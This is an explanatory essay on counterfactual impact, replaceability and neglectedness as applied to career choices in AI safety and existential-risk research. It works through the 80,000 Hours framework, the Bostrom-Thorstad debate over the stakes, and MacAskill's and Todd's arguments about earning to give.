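# Counterfactual impact in choosing a career in existential-risk research

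## The career decision and the terms used to reason about it

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does something and what would happen if they did not. Since the early 2010s, a small group of philosophers and career advisers has urged people to judge jobs by their counterfactual impact instead of by the good that workers can see themselves doing. The advisers now use the idea mostly to steer people towards work on existential risks, above all the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The advisers argue, among other things, that one more person should make an unusually large difference because few people work on these problems.

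A graduate in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, has three job offers. A small nonprofit wants her to research AI safety, or how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. An ordinary software company would pay her $150,000 a year, and she would give $50,000 of it to charity, an approach advisers call earning to give. A charity that fights lead poisoning in poor countries needs someone to work out where shops are selling contaminated paint and spices, using incomplete survey data. She could do any of these jobs well, and she would like to choose the one that does the most good.

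She is invented, but her choice is common. The careers charity 80,000 Hours currently lists both AI safety research and earning to give among its top career paths, and global health among its core problems. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, posed a two-way version of the choice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). In it, a graduate named Sophie can either work as a doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year or pursue a career that pays $150,000 and give away two thirds of it.

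### The terms

Existential catastrophes are a narrow class of disaster. If an engineered virus killed one person in ten and the survivors rebuilt within a century, it would be among the worst events in history but not an existential catastrophe. A virus that killed everyone would be one, and so would a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, which is why the definition mentions potential as well as extinction. Benjamin Todd, the other co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) on the organisation's podcast that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and loss of control to AI are probably the most important and neglected risks.

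For the gap between direct and counterfactual impact, the standard illustration is a surgeon. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd supposes that you become a surgeon and perform 100 life-saving operations. Your direct impact, the good you visibly do in the job, is 100 lives. But if you had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, and most of those patients would have lived anyway. The calculation is a subtraction:

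counterfactual impact = (what happens if you take the job) − (what happens if you don't)

Todd puts no number on the other surgeon, so suppose she would have saved 95 of the same 100 patients. Your counterfactual impact is then 100 − 95 = 5 lives. If the hospital had found nobody else and the patients had gone untreated, it would be 100 − 0 = 100, the same as your direct impact. If the other surgeon was better than you, your counterfactual impact is negative, because the patients as a group would have done better without you. As Todd points out, the example establishes only that your real effect is smaller than it looks. It doesn't show how much smaller, and if your direct impact is very large, even half of it is still large.

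Even this subtraction is incomplete, because the surgeon you beat to the job works somewhere else, perhaps displacing a third surgeon. A full account would have to follow this chain of displacements, which Todd set out to do in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference* (2012).

Replaceability is the extent to which a job's impact would be the same if the next most likely candidate held it, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, an online discussion board. A person can be replaceable in one respect and not in another. If our graduate declines the software job, the company will hire another programmer who writes much the same code but probably won't give away $50,000 a year. MacAskill based an argument for earning to give partly on this difference. The donations may be replaceable too, though, since another donor might have filled the charity's funding gap.

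Marginal value is what one more person or dollar adds, given everyone and everything already there. For example, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff to take on one or two a quarter, according to Qureshi's summary of the interview with Todd. At that pace, the list would last about four to eight years. Another researcher's marginal value to METR depends on which project would get done, or get done sooner, because of the hire, not on the average value of METR's work per employee. If METR starts with its best ideas, that project will be somewhat less valuable than the ones already under way. Todd brings up the backlog as a reason to donate, but it could equally be a reason to apply for a job there. Which helps more depends on whether METR is short of money or of people it would want to hire.

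Marginal value is what one more researcher would add to the field, and it can differ from the counterfactual impact of accepting a particular job. Even if one more AI safety researcher would add a great deal, our graduate doesn't necessarily add that much by accepting the post. If the nonprofit would otherwise have hired an equally good runner-up, who instead takes an ordinary software job, the field has the same number of researchers as if she had declined. She adds the full value of an extra researcher only if her acceptance leaves the field one researcher larger, either because the post would have stayed empty or because the runner-up finds another place in the field.

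Marginal value tends to rise with a problem's neglectedness, which is how few people and how little money already go to it, relative to its size. Lead poisoning, for example, causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as tuberculosis or malaria, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), a philanthropic funder. Yet before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. Other things equal, a dollar should go further on lead poisoning than on either disease. But neglect can end quickly. Coefficient Giving and its partners have since committed over $125 million, so our graduate can't use the old figure to assess the lead charity's offer.

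### Who makes the argument

Most people who reason this way about careers belong to the effective altruism movement or learned to do it there. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then to act on them. They compare causes that other people tend to choose based on personal passion. A career is the largest resource most effective altruists can devote to a cause.

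80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Todd and MacAskill gave a lecture on their early ideas in February 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford, and 80,000 Hours says several people in the audience changed their career plans as a result. 80,000 Hours began that year as a part-time project and hired a full-time team in 2012, which is probably why both years are given as its founding date. It now has more than 50 staff, a podcast and a job board, and has given one-on-one advice to over 7,500 people. More than 3,000 people have told it that they significantly changed their plans because of its work and expect to do more good as a result. These are counterfactual claims, based on people's own accounts of what they would otherwise have done.

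BlueDot Impact is one of two training programmes that matter particularly for AI safety. It grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021 and ran its first AI safety course for 400 people the following year. Many people now enter the field through its courses. It has trained over 10,000 people and raised $71 million, and it describes itself in the course description for *Technical AI Safety* as building "the workforce that protects humanity". It reports that hundreds of former participants now work on making AI go well, so most of the people it has trained are presumably doing something else.

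MATS gives more support to fewer people through a 12-week research fellowship, held mainly in Berkeley and London. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from independent research groups. Fellows get $6,400 a month, housing, meals and a computing budget. MATS (2026) calls reducing the risks from powerful AI one of the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained challenges", meaning that a lack of suitable people limits the work more than a lack of money does. MATS reports that 75% of those who attended before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure counts any fellow who would have entered the field anyway the same as one who would otherwise have worked in, say, banking.

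The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz co-founded it, and have given away more than $5 billion through their own foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving began supporting AI safety in 2015 and says it "jumpstarted" the field. It is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. So the best-known adviser in this area and at least some of the employers it might send our graduate to draw on the same fortune. The advice may still be right, but agreement between these organisations is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones would be.

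80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, while also researching and advising on many others. In March 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would focus its new effort on helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Its reasons were that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, that governments had not yet settled the relevant laws and norms, and that fairly little work had gone into reducing the risks. It called the decision a bet that might not succeed, and still didn't think everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

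80,000 Hours said that it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, and that those areas would become more neglected as a result. Its old articles would stay up, and its job board would keep listing posts like the one at the lead charity, though it would be more selective. By its own reasoning, this neglect makes it more valuable for someone else to provide careers advice for those causes. It seems to accept this, since it said there was room for new projects and pointed to existing ones such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

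Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out in the last week of May 2026 and is a full revision of a guide he self-published about ten years earlier. Despite the organisation's turn towards AI, 80,000 Hours describes the book as "cause-agnostic". It covers what makes a job satisfying, how to have an impact and how to plan a career, and discusses AI where it bears on those questions. New chapters cover the skills likely to hold their value as AI improves and the most pressing AI risks. The 2017 edition had about 60,000 readers, and the publisher, Penguin Random House, hopes for around 200,000 within two years. In a conversation also published in May 2026, the Hoover Institution's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd still used the reasoning behind the surgeon example to argue that being a doctor has less impact than you might think.

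### Ranking careers and owing the best one

Philosophers have paid little attention to career choice, though a career takes up so much of a person's life. MacAskill remarked on this in his 2013 paper, and noted that the few who had written about it mostly asked whether it is permissible to choose a career that isn't altruistic at all. He asked instead which of the careers that aim to help are better than others, and ranked them by what a person has most *altruistic* reason to do. He says explicitly that this ranking is not a claim about what the person is obliged to do, or about what they should do once everything else in their life has been weighed.

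Someone reading a list of top career paths can easily lose this distinction. Suppose our graduate concludes that the safety post would do the most good, but it is on another continent and her father is ill. His illness doesn't lower the post's ranking, but it may well mean that she has no duty to take it. 80,000 Hours doesn't claim otherwise, and says it is fine that many people aren't in a position to give social impact much of their time. It is hard to say how far effective altruists in general believe in a duty to take the most impactful career. An editor of the EA Forum's wiki called this unclear and, partly for that reason, removed a paragraph arguing against such a duty.

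The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that you don't have to choose the career that would do the most good. *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* (2020), his overview for students, separates careers (biochemist) from jobs (this post at this firm). He thinks a career, like a marriage, shapes who you become. Nobody thinks you must marry the person who would be made happiest by it, and so he concludes that you may choose any career you want unless it is wrong in itself. When choosing a job, you must also do your fair share towards improving the world, but no more. His example is Gina, a biochemist who can either do laboratory research that she would enjoy or lobby for the approval of a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi argues that taking the lobbying job would be admirable but that she doesn't owe it to anyone. If she did, she would also have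 to accept the similar offers that would keep coming, and several of her classmates could do the lobbying just as well.

That last reason is replaceability again, here used to lighten a duty, and it gets weaker when few others could do the work, which is when the existential-risk argument is supposed to be strong. Cholbi allows that it might be reasonable to require Gina to try to win approval for the drug if she were the only biochemist who could. Similarly, if AI safety is so short of people that nobody comparable would take our graduate's place, she can't cite her classmates as replacements. But she still has another defence on Cholbi's view, because a fair share is what each person would have to do if everyone did their part, so it doesn't grow when others do nothing. A shortage of people working on a problem may make her contribution more valuable, but it doesn't by itself oblige her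 to contribute.

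## The case that one person matters more in a small field

The claim that a shortage of people makes one more person's work more valuable is the conclusion of a short argument. As the people who make it would put it:

1. The problem is very large, so solving even a small part of it would do a great deal of good.
2. Few people work on it.
3. People take the best opportunities first, so early contributions add more than later ones.
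4. Therefore one more capable person adds more here than in a crowded field.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses childhood vaccination to illustrate how people take the best opportunities first. Immunising children is extremely effective, but governments and several big foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is unlikely to find a top opportunity there. People who try a new problem also learn how solvable it is, and sometimes find it easier than everyone assumed.

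The 401st person in a field adds more progress than the 10,001st because fewer people are already working there. The size of the problem determines how much that extra progress is worth, and it can matter much more than the headcount.

### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours turned this argument into a formula, building on a framework that Coefficient Giving created. Effective altruists usually call its factors importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Against neglectedness*, an essay arguing that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, spells out each factor as a ratio:

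- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person

When you multiply the three together, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra person.

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem would save 10,000 lives, and that each 1% increase in the workforce would solve another 0.01% of it. If 400 people work on the problem now, one more raises the workforce by 0.25%. That solves 0.0025% of the problem and saves 25 lives. If 10,000 people already worked on it, one more would raise the workforce by only 0.01% and save one life.

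Thing of Things' *Effective Altruism* points out that few people put numbers into the equation. 80,000 Hours does, but it uses a points system in which two points stand for a factor of ten. It scores tractability by asking what share of the remaining problem doubling the current effort would solve. When it introduced this definition, it suggested that doubling the resources might reduce the damage by 10–100% for an easy problem and by only 1% for a slow one.

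Under its points system, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when it leads by four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. The 25-fold difference between a field of 400 and a field of 10,000 is worth about 2.8 points. So by that standard, the difference isn't enough to choose AI safety over another cause if the other factors are equal.

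### Why the value falls as the field grows

One more person always raises a field's headcount by 100/*N* per cent, where *N* is the number of people already there. That is just arithmetic. But it doesn't follow that she adds progress in proportion to 1/*N*, because tractability could change as the field grows. Advisers usually assume that it doesn't. On that assumption, going from 400 people to 800 achieves as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, which means that progress grows with the logarithm of the headcount:

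progress = *k* ln *N*

Here *k* is a constant that is larger for more tractable problems. The progress that one more person adds is

*k* ln(*N* + 1) − *k* ln *N* = *k* ln(1 + 1/*N*) ≈ *k*/*N*

The table shows the value of one more person in fields of 400, 1,100 and 10,000 people, relative to the value in the smallest field. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives 400 as 80,000 Hours' estimate for that field. A 2025 count found 1,100, and 10,000 represents a well-established field. For comparison, the table includes a square-root rule, under which progress grows with √*N* and one more person adds in proportion to 1/√*N*.

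| People already in the field | Value of one more (logarithmic) | Value of one more (square root) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,100 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

These values are only relative. If each doubling of the field solves 1% of the problem, the 401st person solves about 0.004% of it. The headcounts are also uncertain. Hilton's 90% confidence interval was 200 to 1,000 people, and one more person adds five times as much if the true number is 200 as if it is 1,000.

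Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a better reason than convenience for using the logarithm. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, he argued that we should expect logarithmic returns in any field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies widely. Suppose a field contains ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take ten each and ten that take a hundred each, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, they spend 10 person-years on the first ten, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. Each time their total effort rises roughly tenfold, they solve another ten problems.

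Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considered what happens if they work on everything at once. The returns still diminish, but often more slowly. In one of his models, with 100 problems of steadily rising difficulty, doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 divides the marginal value by 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. He suspected that this difference came more from the model than from real research, since fields usually find more questions as they go.

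As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cited American drug approvals, which have accumulated at a roughly steady rate although the resources going into drug development have grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, but he acknowledged that other things might too. He also cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root one in young fields. AI safety is young, so the square-root relationship may be the better guide. That would weaken the case for joining a small field in relative terms, but strengthen the case for joining one that has already grown.

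It is also unclear whether *N* should measure all the effort that has ever gone into a field, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument, or the number of people working in it now, which advisers usually use. The two measures give similar comparisons between fields that have been growing exponentially at about the same rate. But a field that has employed 1,000 people for thirty years has probably solved more of its easy problems than one that reached 1,000 last year. A headcount therefore tends to make a new field look less neglected than it is.

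The bigger problem is that the formula treats people as interchangeable. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. If our graduate would be an average AI safety researcher but 25 times better than average at some other work, she would do as much good in that other field with 10,000 people as in AI safety with 400, other things equal. This is why 80,000 Hours adds points for personal fit, which a recruiter who cites only the headcount ignores.

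Jobs within a field also differ in how much one more person would add, which the total headcount doesn't show. If 390 of a field's 400 people were pursuing one approach and ten were pursuing another that is just as promising, the 401st person would add far more by joining the ten.

The formula also assumes that progress comes smoothly, but it doesn't always. When covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. By the logarithmic rule, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million should have achieved as much as raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion, but you can't develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people for $2 million. The early money was useful mainly because much more was coming. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase with scale, but thinks this is more common within organisations than across whole problems.

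### How recruiters use headcounts

The best-known version of the public pitch is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, on his blog For Our Posterity. Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and capabilities research is work on making them more powerful. Aschenbrenner thought there were "plausibly 100,000 ML capabilities researchers in the world" and about 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. Of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff, he counted about seven on the team working on how to align systems more capable than humans.

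This ratio doesn't measure neglectedness as the formula defines it. Adding one person to a field of 300 enlarges it by a third of one per cent, whether there are 10,000 capabilities researchers or a million. The number of capabilities researchers may still matter, since they could make the problem more urgent, and some of them could move into alignment, as Aschenbrenner hoped. But neither possibility shows how much one more alignment researcher would add.

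Aschenbrenner mainly wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop covid vaccines, rather than a 301st researcher. He compared the existing effort to a few grants for basic vaccine science. If that comparison is right, progress in alignment doesn't grow smoothly with the number of researchers, and a person who joins a small group may add very little unless she helps to bring about the large project. So his post is a good argument for a much bigger field, but a weaker one for the claim that people add the most while the field is small.

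80,000 Hours compares AI safety with other causes instead. Its earlier profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working on it directly, and concluded that it might be the world's most pressing problem as a result. In the profile that followed, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) cite the count of 1,100 but think it may be too low, because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. They estimate that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, which they say is still "far, far fewer than the number of people working on other cause areas". The Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000–4,000 employees.

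If the field has grown from 300 people to 3,000, the logarithmic rule implies that one more person adds a tenth of what she would have added in 2022. Some of the increase comes from counting more kinds of work, so the true fall in her impact is probably smaller. AI safety can still be more neglected than environmental protection, but someone who decided to apply when the figure was 300 should redo the calculation, because her reason for applying is now much weaker.

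Counting people can also make a well-funded field look emptier than it is. 80,000 Hours tells readers to score a problem by whichever input, money or people, makes it look more crowded, and to consider future as well as current resources. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, a personal page that encourages people to join the field, quotes the Nature Conservancy comparison from 80,000 Hours and also reports that funders hope to give tens of billions of dollars to AI safety in the coming years. If they do, the field will be much less neglected by the time a new recruit finishes training, though there may also be more jobs.

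The headcount and the stakes in these figures need to refer to the same problem, so it would be a mistake to divide the harm from every risk AI poses by the few hundred people working on alignment. Fenwick and Qureshi partly avoid this by noting that not all of the few thousand people they count work on power-seeking AI. 80,000 Hours warns that an advocate could make almost any problem look more pressing by defining it differently.

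### How much the stakes add

A 25-fold difference in neglectedness is small compared with the differences people claim in importance. On 80,000 Hours' published scale, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is about as good as curing cancer, and cutting it by 10 points is a hundred times better. 80,000 Hours says the scale isn't fully up to date and calls the comparisons extremely uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, existential risk could be the best problem to work on without being especially neglected.

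The most famous estimate of the stakes is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which he considered conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If each person lives a hundred years, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> future people. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

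The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such estimates are too high by many orders of magnitude. The journal *Ethics* published a later version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that creating happy people is good and that we should maximise expected value, but he objects to the arithmetic.

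Bostrom's calculation works only if the 10<sup>−8</sup> is a reduction in the risk that humanity dies out at *any* point in the billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so for humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving them all, the risk in each century has to be under about two in a million. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, put this century's risk at 15–20%, around 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century, and nearly all of it would have to happen in centuries that we can't do much about.

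Suppose, then, that people today can lower only this century's risk, and that the risk stays at 20% in every century. Humanity will last about five centuries on average, so preventing a catastrophe now saves a few centuries of people, not ten million. With a constant risk per century, Thorstad's formula is:

expected lives saved = people per century × reduction in this century's risk ÷ risk per century

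For Bostrom's billion people and a risk of 20% per century, this gives 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives instead of a hundred million. If the risk were 0.1% per century, it would give 10,000 lives.

Fifty lives is still a lot for one person to save. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life, so a malaria charity could save the same number for about $250,000. Whether our graduate should prefer AI safety to the lead charity would depend on what it costs to reduce the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which nobody can measure. Under Bostrom's figure, that cost seemed not to matter, because almost any answer would have favoured existential risk.

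Thorstad applies the same corrections to a hypothetical biosecurity programme that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed in 2017. The programme would spend $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, and on the most favourable of their three models it would save a year of life for between $0.13 and $5. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century and total existential risk is 20% per century, Thorstad finds that the cost rises to $250–1,000 per year of life, worse than his benchmark of about $100 for global health charities. If total risk is 1% per century, the cost is $13–50, which is better than the benchmark. On the other two models, the programme costs more than the benchmark in every case. With these corrections, whether reducing existential risk is a good use of money depends on facts about the risk that few recruiters discuss.

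A higher risk of extinction does not necessarily give people more reason to work on preventing it. If the risk will stay the same in every later century, then the higher it is, the less time humanity gains from preventing a catastrophe now. Thorstad thinks that people who believe the risk is high can claim that the stakes are astronomical only if they accept the Time of Perils hypothesis, that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

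Thorstad's last correction concerns how many people there will be. Bostrom and others mostly estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, while demographers look at how many children people are likely to have. Most demographers expect the population to start falling by about 2100. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at around 1.66 per woman, only another 20–30 billion people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom's estimate is several hundred thousand times larger. A projection over many centuries could easily be wrong, but the error would have to be very large for Bostrom's estimate to be right.

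Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that these corrections don't lower the stakes nearly enough. The pseudonymous blogger supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that it would get there before something else killed everyone. Together these make reducing existential risk only 100 times less valuable. A 1% chance that people will fill space with happy minds reduces the value by another factor of 100. Bentham's Bulldog starts from an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people, so these reductions still leave an expected 10<sup>48</sup>.

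Bentham's Bulldog is right about the averaging. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century and 1% sure that humanity will soon be safe for a billion years. On Bostrom's population figures, the expected number of future people is then about 10<sup>14</sup>, almost all of it from the 1% chance of safety. Putting your average estimate of the risk into Thorstad's formula would be a mistake, because the expected number depends on how likely a permanently safe future is, and so on the Time of Perils hypothesis. Thorstad and Bentham's Bulldog therefore largely agree about what the astronomical figures depend on, but disagree about whether an unproven chance of permanent safety should decide the matter.

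One commenter on the reply, mhendric, observed that the argument now needs extra assumptions, including that some powerful technology could reduce all the other risks to zero, and that this will make it less attractive to many people, including funders. Another, Arepo, said that bigger promised rewards usually come with smaller chances of getting them, and saw no reason why astronomical rewards should be different. Arepo also objected to the suggestion in Bentham's Bulldog's post that the expected value is infinite, arguing that if one action has some chance of an infinite payoff, so does every other action, so infinite expected value can't be used to choose between them.

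Our graduate needs a view on this to compare the safety nonprofit with the lead charity, but not to compare two AI safety jobs, since the stakes are the same for both.

### Whether the problem is neglected for a reason

People might avoid a problem because they can't do much about it, and in that case a low headcount is a reason to be cautious about joining. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and gives ageing as an example. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its underlying causes. Many scientists think this would be very hard, which is one reason so few try.

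The formula accounts for this objection by giving a nearly hopeless problem a low tractability score. If a field has 25 times fewer people but each percentage increase in effort solves 25 times less of the problem, one more person adds no more there than in the larger field. But tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score, according to 80,000 Hours, because it involves predicting the future. Headcounts are much easier to find, so a reader can easily give them too much weight. The two factors also aren't independent, because informed people staying away from a problem is some evidence about how tractable it is.

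How strongly a field's small size suggests that good opportunities remain depends on why others stayed away. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other altruists could already be expected to solve the problem. For existential risk, a plausible reason they wouldn't is that most of the people who would benefit haven't been born, so they can't buy protection or vote for it. 80,000 Hours also cites an argument that if you care about something *X* times as much as the average person does, you should expect to have *X* times as much impact by working on it, judged by your own values. Others stop when further work no longer seems worthwhile to them, leaving opportunities that you would value more. This argument works only if they stopped because they cared less. If they stopped because they knew more about what was possible, the remaining opportunities may not be especially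 valuable.

AI complicates this argument because companies have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions. Aschenbrenner noted that all the leading labs were training their models on human ratings of the answers, and that this worked quite well for the models of the time. A count of people who say they work on existential risk won't include this work. 80,000 Hours accounts for such indirect effort under tractability rather than neglectedness, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. But Aschenbrenner argued that human ratings probably won't be enough once systems do things too complicated for people to check. If so, the companies' commercial work could leave the most dangerous part of the problem neglected.

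Aschenbrenner also claimed that the lack of progress on alignment was "~zero evidence" that the problem couldn't be solved. He wrote that the effort put into it so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, let alone AGI. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that 300 people would have solved the problem by 2023 if it were solvable. But it isn't a reason for optimism, and it gets weaker as the field grows. For positive evidence, he relied on his view that researchers could increasingly test their ideas on real systems.

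AI researchers generally seem to think that AI safety research is hard and that too little of it is done. In a 2023 survey that Fenwick and Qureshi cite, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to get higher priority, and most said that alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Difficult research can still be worthwhile, especially if the stakes are high.

Some people who are very worried about AI are more pessimistic than that. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* argues that technical alignment work won't succeed in the time that is probably left, though some people should still try it. Someone who agrees could still work on AI risk through policy. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* called technical research "extremely neglected", with only 100–200 people doing it full time, but its author had also come to think that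 technical research was less tractable, and policy work more tractable, than before. A person could therefore accept that AI safety overall is neglected for bad reasons and still think there is a good reason why few people do the job she has been offered.

A small chance of success can be enough to justify the work. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. By that rule, a 1% chance that doubling the effort would solve alignment is as good as solving 1% of it for certain. But someone else might put the chance at 0.01%, and there is little evidence to show which estimate is right. At 0.01%, one more person in a field of four would be expected to add only as much as one more in a field of 400 would at 1%.

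## The objection that someone else would have done the job

These estimates measure what one more person would add to a field. Taking a job often doesn't add a person, because the employer would otherwise have hired someone else. MacAskill used this point to argue that Sophie, the graduate choosing between working as a doctor in the developing world and earning enough to give away $100,000 a year, would do far more good by giving.

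Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week in the charity job. Such jobs are highly competitive, so someone else will do the work if she doesn't. If the charity selects well, that person will be slightly less effective, and might save nine lives a week. Sophie would then save only one additional life a week by taking the job. If she took the lucrative job instead and donated, almost all the good her donations did would be additional, because whoever took that job in her place would probably give away very little.

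MacAskill gives three other reasons for preferring donations. Sophie's $100,000 would pay for two charity workers on $50,000 each. She could give it to the best charity she knows of, whereas she can only work for one that will hire her. This matters a lot if charities differ as much as he thinks. He cites a finding that the best health programmes in the developing world do 60 times as much good as the median one with the same resources. She could also redirect her donations if she changed her mind about which cause is best, which is much easier than changing careers.

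He then multiplies. On figures he calls conservative, a typical graduate's donations would fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half of the benefit of her charity job would have happened anyway. If the direct impact of that job is 1, then:

- taking the charity job adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- donating adds 2 × 10 = 20
- donating is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times better

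Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two. Without it, donating would still be 20 times better. (If nine tenths of the benefit would have happened anyway, as in the example of the ten lives, donating would be 200 times better.) The largest factor comes from assuming that she would fund a much better charity than the one she would join. That assumption doesn't hold if her job offer comes from the organisation she would most like to fund.

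Suppose our graduate thinks the safety nonprofit is the best use of money she knows of, and that employing a researcher there costs $100,000 a year. The $50,000 a year she could donate would pay for half a researcher. If she takes the job, the nonprofit gets her. If she declines and donates, it gets the runner-up plus half of another researcher, who is probably no better than the runner-up. If the runner-up would do 90% as well as she would, declining gives the nonprofit up to 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 times what she would contribute by taking the job, and she should probably donate. If the runner-up would do only half as well, declining gives it up to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 times as much, and she should take the job. The two options are equal if the runner-up would do two thirds as well.

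All this assumes that the nonprofit can hire another researcher with her money. If good applicants are waiting, it can, but then she is also easy to replace. If there are none, she is hard to replace, and the nonprofit will have trouble hiring a substitute. So the argument for earning to give is strongest in fields with many able applicants and too few funded posts, and recruiters don't usually describe AI safety that way.

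Suppose, though, that the post has attracted many able applicants. Even if the field is tiny and the problem enormous, she may add little by accepting, for the same reason that Sophie adds one life and not ten. People have changed their plans because of this argument. *The Bittersweetness of Replaceability* is a first-person account by someone who planned to save lives as an infectious disease researcher and found reading about replaceability a "gut punch". The writer concluded that getting a competitive research post would at best mean displacing applicants who were roughly as good, and became deeply depressed while finishing a degree that no longer seemed useful. The writer also admits being mediocre at laboratory work, which is a reason to look elsewhere whether or not anyone else wants the job.

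### Todd's reply and his apology

Todd wrote the 2015 article with the surgeon example partly because he kept seeing people reason like this. They would consider a job at a high-impact nonprofit, decide that someone else would do it otherwise, and conclude that they wouldn't have much impact. 80,000 Hours now thought this was wrong in most circumstances, and Todd gave three reasons:

1. The employer might not find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and then nobody would do the job.
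2. The employer's first choice may be much better than its second. Organisations often say that they find it very hard to hire.
3. The person who would otherwise have taken the job can go and work for another good organisation.

The article also contains an apology. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested early on that you could just compare yourself with whoever would have taken the job instead, and that your direct impact was typically near zero. It had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Todd worried that, as a result, some people had been too quick to rule out jobs in high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. The organisation had known people were misusing the idea, but he had put off correcting them because he wanted to write a fuller analysis first. He thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

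He didn't withdraw the argument for earning to give. Few people donate 30% or more of their income, so if you do, that money very likely wouldn't have gone to charity otherwise. But he now thought this was a weaker reason to earn to give than being unusually good at making money or being able to move your donations to whichever cause is most pressing.

Todd's three reasons show that replaceability *might* not matter much. How much it matters depends on the job, and there is some theory and a little evidence on each reason.

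### Whether the post would stay empty

Some employers hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a set number of posts. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn calls this threshold hiring and gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example. He thought the firm was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work, so taking a job there wouldn't keep anyone else from getting one. If you turned the job down, the firm would have one fewer employee.

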